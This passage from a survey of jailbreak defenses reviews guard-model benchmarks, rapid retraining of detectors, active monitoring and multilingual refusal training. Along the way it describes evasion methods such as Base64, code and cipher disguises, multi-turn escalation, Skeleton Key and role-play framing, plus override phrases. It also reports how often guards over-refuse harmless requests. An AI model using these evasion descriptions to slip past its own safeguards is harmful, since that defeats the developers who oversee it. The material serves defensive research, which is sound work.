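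Those accuracy figures count both blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones as successes, but the two sets contain different proportions of each. The public set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set had 135 and 10. A guard that blocked nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points caused entirely by the different mix of prompts.

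Young's totals allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught. The last two columns below assume that every guard allowed the ten new harmless prompts. If a guard blocked all ten, its true figure in the last column would be about seven points higher.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
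| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 43% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% | 46% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Blocks nothing | 38% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain after this correction. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop mostly disappears, because the guard already missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in the public set.

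A guard can also have a small gap without detecting much. One that guessed at random would have no gap, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. It caught more of the new ones than Qwen3Guard, but it also wrongly blocked 25.7% of harmless prompts across the whole test. Some of its errors came from failing to classify prompts at all, and in 11.1% of its responses it replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead. Young reports that it classified 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and allowed 12.5%, which apparently leaves more than a third without a usable verdict. If a developer blocked those prompts too, the guard would be much stricter than the accuracy figures suggest.

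The new set has only ten harmless prompts, too few to show whether a guard can distinguish harmful professional requests from legitimate ones. A guard that blocked every question mentioning research or business might score very well on the set, but it would be useless to most companies.

### Why the new prompts got through

Young suggests that guards may have seen the public prompts in training, or learned the style of the public collections too closely. Either would explain Qwen3Guard's results, but Young concedes that the study cannot establish this. The new prompts differ from the old ones in wording, framing and often in what they ask for, and any of these differences could have made the new prompts harder.

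Some of the test prompts may also fall outside the guards' harm policies. Young's published examples include a customer asking for a late refund because of a death in the family, a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a question about how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. The test counted allowing prompts in these categories as an error, but a guard with a policy on weapons and fraud could reasonably allow all three. Other examples consist only of an instruction to ignore earlier instructions or drop all restrictions. A filter for known patterns should catch those, but they contain no harmful request for a content classifier to detect.

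The annotators who labeled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that they shared an idea of what to refuse, but the guards' developers may not have shared it. Other requests in the new set, such as one for ways to bypass multi-factor authentication, are closer to what a guard should stop. Without the full set, it is hard to tell how much of the fall in accuracy comes from disagreements about what to refuse.

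The results on public prompts also show that memorization is an incomplete explanation. Averaged across the guards, the error rate was 96.8% on the new business-framed prompts, 56.9% on jailbreaks collected from actual use, and 54.8% on another public collection of jailbreaks. Only plain harmful requests from a standard benchmark were reliably easier, with error rates of 8.9% to 27.8% depending on the category. At least seven of the ten guards failed on the same 291 prompts, which Young describes as mostly role play and requests framed as research. The new set had only 145 prompts, so at least half of the 291 must have been public. Many guards therefore missed jailbreaks from the oldest and best-known family, even though public examples were available for training.

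### Whether smaller guards do better

Young found that the smaller guard was more accurate in two model families. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9% overall against 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4% against 54.7% for ShieldGemma-9B. Young suggests that larger models may have more capacity to memorize benchmark patterns.

The LlamaGuard result looks more like a difference in strictness. The smaller version caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and the larger one 21.8%, but the smaller one also failed to allow 36% of harmless prompts, against 3% for the larger. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves 22 points for the smaller guard and 19 for the larger, so they were about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Strictness raised accuracy in this test, where almost two thirds of the prompts were harmful.

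ShieldGemma-2B separated the two kinds better than ShieldGemma-9B overall, but scored lower on the new prompts (27.6% versus 29.7%). It also had the wider gap between the public and new sets, the opposite of what the memorization theory predicts. Its overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when Young changed the template used to present prompts, a much larger difference than its lead over ShieldGemma-9B.

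Feng and colleagues compared three model families, including LlamaGuard 3, and found that the smaller versions in each were generally easier to mislead with refusal wording. When Anthropic built its own classifiers, it found that larger models made more robust ones. Young's comparison is too weak to support choosing a small guard for its robustness.

### The same requests in three disguises

Young's two sets differ in content as well as form, so they can't show whether a guard recognizes the same request in a different form. Yang and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale. They took 100 unsafe requests written in ordinary language, rewrote each in three ways, and gave all the versions to LlamaGuard-8B.

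The guard blocked 72% of the plain requests. It blocked 50% when a template split the request into pieces for the model to reassemble, 20% when the request was embedded in computer code, and 12% when it was in Base64. With 100 prompts in each group, chance could move any of these figures by up to about ten points, which is too little to explain the drops.

A guard that classified by content alone would have scored about the same every time. The failures fit mismatched generalization, here in the guard rather than the chat model. Yang and colleagues infer that the disguises were new to LlamaGuard because guards of this kind are trained mainly on natural language. The Base64 result could also mean that the guard couldn't decode the text, which would be a failure of safety-capability parity. That explanation is less convincing for the code disguise, since the request is still legible in the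 paper's example. The test included no harmless requests in the same disguises, so it is unclear whether LlamaGuard blocked prompts for their harmful content or just for their unusual form.

Fomin's much larger comparison had similar results. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while a general-purpose Llama model acting as a judge caught 60.0% of the jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues later retrained guards on the new attacks, which quickly raised the guards' scores.

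### Results by attack family and the cost in harmless requests

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), compared 13 guard configurations against nine attacks. They use "guardrail" for any external mechanism that monitors a model's prompts, responses or internal activity, including guard models. The table gives the share of attempts from seven of the attacks that four guards let through when checking only the user's side of the exchange. Prompt Guard is a very small classifier from Meta, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

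| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from actual use | 0% | 56% | 3% | 1% |
| Automated variations on handwritten templates | 0% | 68% | 0% | 2% |
| Prompts another model wrote and refined | 94% | 46% | 6% | 7% |
| Requests split into fragments | 94% | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| Requests in Bengali | 100% | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| Prepared multi-turn conversations | 99.5% | 97% | 76% | 74% |
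| Multi-turn conversations adapted to the target | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Prompt Guard behaves much like the pattern filter in the cake example. It stopped every jailbreak that people had already circulated and every automated variation on a known template, but almost none of the attacks in the last five rows. WildGuard and GuardReasoner caught more kinds of disguised attack, but also missed most of the multi-turn conversations, in which each message can look innocent. Wang and colleagues grouped the attacks by technique, not by whether each guard had trained on them, so the table doesn't show which failures involved attack families that were new to the guard.

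A prompt that passes the guard can still fail on the chat model. All the Bengali requests passed Prompt Guard, but Llama-3-8B, the model it was protecting, gave fully harmful answers to only 4.4% of them. Vicuna-13B, which has weaker safety training, did so for 25.4%. The adaptive conversations succeeded against Llama-3-8B 91% of the time with no guard and 92% with GuardReasoner checking the prompts.

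The stricter guards also blocked more harmless requests. Wang and colleagues measured this on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look toxic. The highest refusal rate was 8.3% on the ordinary instructions and 22.1% on the toxic-looking prompts, the latter for a method that asks a language model to pick out harmful parts of the user's request. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the toxic-looking prompts when it checked only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also saw the chat model's answer. Including the answer raised the average attack success rate only slightly, from 14.3% to 15.8%, compared with 23.7% for Llama-3-8B without a guard. Seeing the answer presumably helps because a harmless question with alarming words in it usually gets a harmless reply, but the user has to wait for the model to finish before the guard can start.

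Prompt Guard ranked first overall because it is fast, uses very little memory and seldom blocks harmless prompts. Those qualities accounted for three of the five measures in the ranking, and attack resistance for the other two. Prompt Guard could suit a product whose users mostly paste in jailbreaks they found online, but it would offer almost no protection against someone who writes in Bengali.

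## Detectors retrained as new jailbreaks appear

Prompt Guard's weakness against unfamiliar attacks would matter less if its developer could retrain it soon after a new technique appeared, much as antivirus companies update their software. The best argument for classifying jailbreaks by pattern is that a developer may be able to learn a new pattern quickly, even though nobody can predict it.

Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* (November 2024). They were pessimistic about the alternative, a defense that resists every attack from the start, because attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest new defenses within hours of release.

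### From one example to a thousand

The experiment simulates a company that has just noticed six jailbreak strategies and has one successful example of each. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads an example, summarizes its strategy, and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request.
2. The model does this about 1,000 times for each strategy. Peng and colleagues call this step "jailbreak proliferation".
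3. The company adapts its defense using the original examples, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts.
4. The researchers attack again, first with the same strategies applied to new requests, and then with a variant of each strategy that the defense has not seen.

They tested three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), each behind a copy of Llama Guard 2 that checked the prompts. They assumed the company could recognize a jailbroken answer afterward but not in time to stop it, for instance because careful review takes too long.

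| Strategy | Version the defense learned from | Variant used as a test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the prompt until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of some code or a table to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Also asks for an opening phrase of agreement |
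| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Contains more examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation moves gradually toward the forbidden topic | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | The request is in a Caesar cipher or number codes | The request is in Morse code |

### Regular expressions and a fine-tuned guard

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of adapting the defense:

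- Regular expressions, which are rules for matching text. A language model writes one for each known attack and revises it if it misses the attack or matches a harmless prompt. The system blocks any prompt that matches any rule.
- Fine-tuning the guard model on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- A simple classifier that works from a numerical summary of each prompt.
- Showing the guard the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt, without retraining it.
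- A reminder about safety, written by a language model, that the system adds to the user's prompt.

With one example of each observed strategy, regular expressions and fine-tuning both cut the success rate of those attacks by a factor of more than 15. On variants of the strategies, regular expressions lost much more of their effectiveness than fine-tuning did, because a rule that matches a string of number codes would not normally match the dots and dashes of Morse code. Averaged across the chat models, fine-tuning reduced attack success from its original rate by 99.6% on the observed strategies (a factor of more than 240) and by 93.6% on the variants (a factor of more than 15).

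When trained only on the original examples, repeated to fill out the training set, the fine-tuned guard let 12% of attacks succeed across both tests. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it let about 1.3% succeed. The imitations helped regular expressions less, roughly halving the share of attacks that got past them. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped the fine-tuned guard, though not consistently.

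### How different the variants were

All six variants belong to strategies the defense had already seen. The benchmark never trains the guard on five strategies and tests it on the sixth, so it doesn't measure performance on unseen strategies.

Some of the variants were also closer to the training data than they appear. The guard learned from all six strategies at once, and the observed ReNeLLM attacks already included the misspellings and random characters used in the PAIR variant. The encoded Crescendo conversations combine two observed strategies, although the encodings differ. The 93.6% figure is therefore good evidence that a fine-tuned guard can handle small changes and some new combinations, which is more than regular expressions could do. It is weak evidence about attacks that differ more from the training data.

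Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test, in which the variation among attacks came from real attackers instead of a researcher's list. The company took about 16,000 prompts from people trying to break an earlier classifier and split them by date. Training on imitations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But all the prompts came from the same red-teaming effort, so many of the later attacks probably reused earlier techniques.

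The effect of retraining on harmless requests is less certain. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only slightly raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts, but the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They acknowledge that part of the guard's measured performance may come from adapting to WildChat. In Anthropic's test, the share of harmless advanced biology questions that were blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thinks that more harmless biology examples in training would probably fix this.

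Training on imitations can also teach a guard to recognize a jailbreak's framing rather than the harmful request inside it. Peng and colleagues print some imitations that lost the original's harmful purpose, including a Skeleton Key prompt that ends by asking how to make an emergency warning device from household items. The training set seems to have kept such failures, because its size matches the full thousand attempts per strategy.

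### Ten months of jailbreaks

The rapid response experiment presents all six strategies at once, but real jailbreaks appear one after another and spread at different speeds. To study this, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users shared prompts and voted on them. The researchers simulated ten jailbreak attempts a day. On average, they picked half of the prompts by total votes, as a novice might, and half by recent gain in votes, as an enthusiast might. They then inserted a different harmful question into each prompt. Another 900 jailbreaks came from a collection of forum posts, which the researchers relabeled because many of the original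 labels were unsuitable for training a detector.

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and never updated it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained two other detectors every week, one on human labels and the other on its own classifications from the week before. With each detector set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed one caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and both retrained ones caught 99.7%.

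Training the detector on its own labels worked here because the jailbreaks changed slowly. In the cake example, the retired baker might become a pastry chef and then a museum guide who knows recipes. If the detector still labels the pastry chef prompt a jailbreak, it can train on that prompt and get better at detecting the museum guide version. If attackers switch straight to Base64, the detector may label those prompts harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

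Self-labeling also needs enough human-labeled data to start with. When people labeled only the first week and the detector then retrained monthly on its own labels, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks while blocking 0.3% of harmless prompts, almost the same as a detector that never retrained (95.5%). Self-labeling helped smaller models less than human labeling did. With the limit on blocked harmless prompts set at 1%, TinyLlama, for example, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 94.6% with its own labels and 99.7% with human ones. Piet and colleagues ran these extra comparisons only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

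The headline result is also limited because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates with different questions inserted, so detectors were often tested on templates they had already seen. The researchers excluded multi-turn attacks and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could send disguised requests that the detector labels harmless, so that retraining teaches it to accept them.

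### Finding a jailbreak by its effect

To see the effect of a sudden change, Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. These attacks search for text to add to a harmful request, and the result can look like nonsense. Of the prompts that obtained harmful answers, the self-labeling detector caught only 14% from GCG and 10% from AutoDAN.

The researchers had a second method for such cases, which they call active monitoring. It starts from the observation that a general-purpose jailbreak should work for many different requests:

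1. A moderation tool checks the chat model's answers. The monitor investigates a prompt further only if the answer was harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful question (the "payload") from the rest of the prompt (the "template").
3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful questions into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small chat model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports the template as a jailbreak.

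Sometimes the small model answers the original question ten times instead of the new ones. All ten answers are then harmful, but they contain only one kind of harm. Counting kinds of harm therefore keeps the monitor from classifying a single-purpose prompt as a general jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It did worse than the self-labeling detector on the main dataset: with 1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, it found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had obtained harmful answers, while the self-labeling detector found 99.8% of all jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to point human analysts to new techniques, which the analysts can then add to the training data of the faster self-labeling detector.

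The method doesn't depend on what the template looks like, so it avoids the main problem with pattern-level categories, but it has other problems. The monitor acts only after the chat model has given a harmful answer, and it is designed not to flag jailbreaks that work for just one request. The small chat model was Mistral-7B, which raises the issue of safety-capability parity. If a jailbreak relies on a cipher that the main model can read and Mistral can't, the test answers will be harmless and the monitor won't flag the template.

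### Updating guards in 2025 and 2026

Another way to find new attacks is to look for unfamiliar prompts, as Yang and colleagues designed their small GPT-2 guard to do. The guard measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of the ordinary safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If the prompt is far from both, the guard treats it as a possible new jailbreak and updates a small part of itself. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on an attack, but more for Base64 and Zulu. However, every unfamiliar prompt in these tests was a jailbreak, so the results don't show how the guard would handle harmless unfamiliar prompts, such as Base64 pasted in by a programmer.

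Harmful content in ordinary wording presents the opposite problem. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found that this guard did not react to two new categories of misinformation because the prompts did not look unusual. They had built a competing system for Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has used it since April 2026 to update a 1.7-billion-parameter commercial guard.

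Sangfor's security team collects at least 30 examples of a new threat and confirms that it is real. If the threat is a new disguise, language models identify its features and apply them to both harmful and harmless requests from a large pool. If it is a new kind of content, the models write both harmful and legitimate requests on the topic. Other automated steps check the roughly 4,000 resulting prompts and keep all those that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones. The system then retrains the guard from its base model on the data from every round so far.

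Ming and colleagues followed six updates to the guard. The table gives its F1 score on each threat, out of 100. The score falls when the guard misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of update | What was new | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | Content | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
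| Misinformation about physical dangers | Content | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | Content | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | Disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | Disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update made the guard very good at detecting the threat it targeted, and the guard kept that ability through later rounds. But training on one threat did little to improve detection of the next. The first five updates raised the score on mathematical symbols by about 11 points, and the sixth, the first to include that disguise, raised it by another 28. The updates did generalize within a family of attacks, and the final guard scored between 92 and 97 on separate test sets that the researchers made by reproducing published attacks with the same three disguises.

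The role-play update shows the value of including harmless prompts that use the same framing as the jailbreaks. The original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones, in effect treating role play itself as dangerous. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that write the training data are weak in such languages. The security team then took over. The system doesn't yet cover multi-turn conversations.

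Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step because it makes the system harder to poison. Other developers have removed people from the process. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that searches for newly released jailbreak datasets at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and automatically selects popular ones. This search can't find unpublished attacks. The guard in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continuously against an automated attacker whose methods also evolve, rather than waiting for outside attacks. It caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts on nine benchmarks, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmless prompts it blocked.

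### When fast updates are enough

Whether a developer can rely on fast updates depends on how much harm attackers can do before the update arrives. Roughly,

harm before the fix = (days to notice + days to fix) × successful uses per day × harm per use

Suppose the maker of the cake-refusing model takes ten days to notice a jailbreak and three more to fix it, while users extract 20 recipes a day. Users will get 260 recipes in total. Noticing the jailbreak a week sooner would prevent 140 of those extractions, while cutting the repair time to one day would prevent 40.

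Researchers have made much more progress on repairing detectors than on noticing new jailbreaks. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours include the time to confirm a threat, but not the time before anyone suspects one. The company often learns of new harmful content from customers, such as a bank that found gambling requests in its traffic. An automated search also groups unfamiliar conversations, but it alerts the security team only when a group contains at least 30 of them.

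Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tried to tell from a series of attack prompts whether they come from a method the defender has never seen. For each known method k, their detector estimates p, the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. It then calculates

evidence against method k = average of −log p over the last ten prompts

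The detector raises an alarm if the evidence against every known method stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources. A version that used the whole history of the series detected 64.8%, but old prompts could keep affecting it after the attacker changed methods. Adding either version to an existing guard caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gains are useful, but the series contained only attacks, while most prompts that real companies receive are harmless.

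Companies can also pay people to report jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues point out that monitoring and reporting work best if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of malicious users. An attacker who finds an unusual method and keeps it private could use it for a long time.

The second condition is that the developer must respond faster than the harm develops. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this an explicit requirement for a hypothetical developer. If the developer needs up to a month to notice and correct a problem, its estimate of the risk one month ahead must stay below an agreed limit, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. The month is a placeholder. A slower developer would have to look further ahead and might have to restrict access to the model sooner.

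Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the results of Peng and colleagues as an important reason for believing that the company can fix jailbreaks quickly. The protections, used in a real product, guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though at first the classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but deploying it can take days. The company expects simpler fixes to take one to ten days in total.

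Anthropic also estimated that highly effective universal jailbreaks (single strategies that obtain detailed answers to most questions in a domain) would be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten. If each repair takes five days, a new jailbreak of this kind can become public at most once every 25 to 50 days. The estimate therefore depends on the classifiers being hard to break, as well as on fast repair.

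Finally, Peng and colleagues consider fast updates inadequate by themselves when one harmful answer could directly cause great damage. Anthropic argues that its case is different, because a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon, and a jailbreak that lasts a few days would not provide them. The company admits it is less sure of its protection if a small amount of guidance is enough. For example, someone might obtain a detailed plan in one session and carry it out later without the model, and updating the classifier after that session would not prevent this.

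## Safety training on many kinds of attack

Updating a guard leaves the chat model behind it unchanged, so when a disguised prompt gets past the guard, the outcome depends on what the model has learned to refuse. Mismatched generalization is a reason to extend refusal training to the languages, encodings, formats and tasks the model can already handle. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it resists them. Developers can't train on every attack, so the approach depends on whether training on some kinds of attack also protects against others. The most useful evidence comes from testing the model on attacks, languages and tasks that researchers left out of training.

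### Mining real conversations for tactics

Broad training needs varied examples, and in 2024 public safety datasets contained few elaborate jailbreaks. Researchers at the University of Washington, Allen AI and two other universities looked for better material in two large public logs of chatbot conversations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes their procedure:

1. They collected single-message conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer.
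2. They gave each prompt to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that obtained a harmful answer.
3. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand.
4. GPT-4 went through the full set. For each prompt, it extracted the plain request and listed the tactics, defining any that were not among the 35.
5. The researchers grouped tactics whose definitions were similar.

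This produced 105,438 instances of jailbreak tactics, sorted into 5,688 groups. Some users put a content warning before the harmful material, some blamed the model in advance for refusing, and some presented the harm as a joke. The average prompt used 6.3 tactics, compared with about two in the public safety datasets.

The figure of 5,688 depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one, and it grows with the number of prompts, so it is not a complete count of jailbreak tactics. The much smaller *Do Anything Now* collection, with 666 prompts, contained 510 groups. All of the groups are pattern-level categories, because GPT-4 labeled what was visible in a prompt, not why the prompt worked.

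### Recombining the tactics

The researchers used this catalogue to build a training set, WildJailbreak. They started with plain harmful requests written by GPT-4, picked two to seven tactics at random for each, and had a language model rewrite the request using them. In the cake example, one rewrite might combine the retired baker with a content warning and a table to fill in, and another might combine a joke with a claim of authority. Filters removed rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. The correct response to each remaining rewrite was the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain request.

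Recombination mainly made the successful attacks more varied. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests, barely more than the 78.6% for PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a prompt. The researchers also gave each method 30 tries to find a set number of different successful attacks on one request. Averaged over targets of one to five attacks, recombination met the target 60.1% of the time and PAIR 44.9%.

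Only about half of WildJailbreak's 262,000 prompts are harmful. The full set consists of

- 50,050 plain harmful requests;
- 82,728 disguised harmful requests;
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, for instance because they contain alarming words;
- 78,706 harmless requests disguised with the same tactics as the harmful ones.

The disguised harmless requests are meant to prevent over-refusal. If half of the requests from bakers in the training data are for a bread recipe and are answered, the model can't succeed by refusing every request from a baker.

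Safety training uses both kinds of classification. Mismatched generalization gives a reason to train on many kinds of attack, and a catalogue of attack patterns supplies the prompts. The catalogue can be less complete than one used for a filter, because it doesn't need to contain the next attack. It only has to be varied enough for the model to learn that disguising a request doesn't change what someone is asking for.

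### Results on jailbreaks from another source

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed all refusals, and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They also trained versions on only some of the four kinds of prompt. The first three columns give attack success rates on plain harmful requests from a standard benchmark, new prompts made by the WildJailbreak method, and jailbreaks from *Do Anything Now*. The last column gives the share of disguised harmless prompts that the model refused.

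| Safety data added | Plain requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | *Do Anything Now* | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
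| Harmful and disguised only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

The model trained only on plain prompts is a good example of mismatched generalization. It refused nearly every harmful request in plain language but answered more than half of the new WildJailbreak attacks.

The model trained on all four kinds of data also resisted most jailbreaks from another source, a set of *Do Anything Now* prompts, though one in seven still worked. On a model trained on older public safety data, 27.3% worked, even though that data included *Do Anything Now* prompts. The researchers suspect that the model-written answers in the older data were poor examples to imitate. The test prompts were probably not very novel, since they circulated widely in 2023 and users whose conversations ended up in the chat logs must have pasted in many like them. The test therefore measures resistance to new variants of known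 families more than to an unseen family.

When trained without harmless look-alikes, the model refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal that uses plain questions, would have shown almost none of this problem. On XSTest, the model trained only on harmful prompts refused 10.0% of harmless questions, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds.

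Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data also seems to have improved resistance to outside attacks. The success rate of the *Do Anything Now* jailbreaks fell from 36.7% to 14.0%, and from 44.3% to 16.0% when all the prompts were disguised. On WildJailbreak's own attacks, the models trained only on harmful prompts did slightly better. Shortcut learning could explain both results, since those models may have learned to refuse anything written in the WildJailbreak style, which would help less against other styles. But the mixed training sets were presumably larger too, so the comparison doesn't establish whether shortcut learning was the cause.

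Safety training reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it follows ordinary instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. Even 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but it took tens of thousands for the model to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time.

### Languages left out of training

Languages allow a cleaner test than tactics because translation changes only the form of a request. Some recent models still answer harmful requests more often in other languages than in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested several open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the 200 original English requests but 13.7% of the translated versions. By contrast, Qwen3.5-27B answered at most 0.5% in either case, and Llama-3.3-70B answered more often in English (13.0%)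 than in translation (5.3%).

Training data in other languages is hard to produce, partly because language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided these refusals by replacing the harmful words with labeled blanks, translating the resulting template, and filling the blanks in the new language. For example, if lemon cake recipes were forbidden, a model could still translate into Welsh a recipe request with the food left blank. Filling the blank with the Welsh for "lemon cake" would produce a forbidden request, and filling it with the Welsh for "bread" would produce a similar but harmless one.

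They fine-tuned several open models on this data in 44 languages, mixed with general instruction examples, and then trained them further on preferred and rejected answers. The test used different harmful requests and included 16 languages absent from the new safety data. The table gives non-English attack success rates for three of the models before and after training.

| Model | Trained languages, before | After | Held-out languages, before | After |
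|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Resistance carried over almost completely to the held-out languages. Some of them have close relatives in the training data, as Bosnian does in Croatian and Serbian. Basque and Georgian have none, but attack success against Apertus still fell from 13.7% in both languages to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian.

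Safety training worked less well in some languages than the averages suggest. The success rate of attacks on Apertus in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, even though the training data included Swahili, a related language. In Hausa, it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. Including a language in training did not guarantee protection in it. Amharic was one of the training languages, but the success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, perhaps because Olmo had previously known too little Amharic to give a harmful answer.

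The effect on harmless requests varied by model. After training, Apertus refused 6.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful, averaged across languages, down from 10.3%. Llama's rate rose slightly, from 4.5% to 5.3%, and Olmo's rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. These rates may be too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues think the general examples in the training mix may have caused this drop.

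### How far English alone goes

Those results don't show how many languages a developer needs, because no model received the same training in English only. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) made that comparison for 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which other people had deliberately removed the ability to refuse. They then retrained each model to refuse harmful prompts in different sets of languages and tested it on 1,400 prompts per language.

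The table gives average attack success rates. The "high-resource" languages, which have a lot of text available, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The "low-resource" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Languages in training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
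| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training only in English produced most of the improvement in every language. In the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, attacks in Slovenian still succeeded 19.8% of the time after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. In the smaller model, English-only training worked better for the low-resource languages than training in all twelve. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is insufficient, but their results support this only for the larger model.

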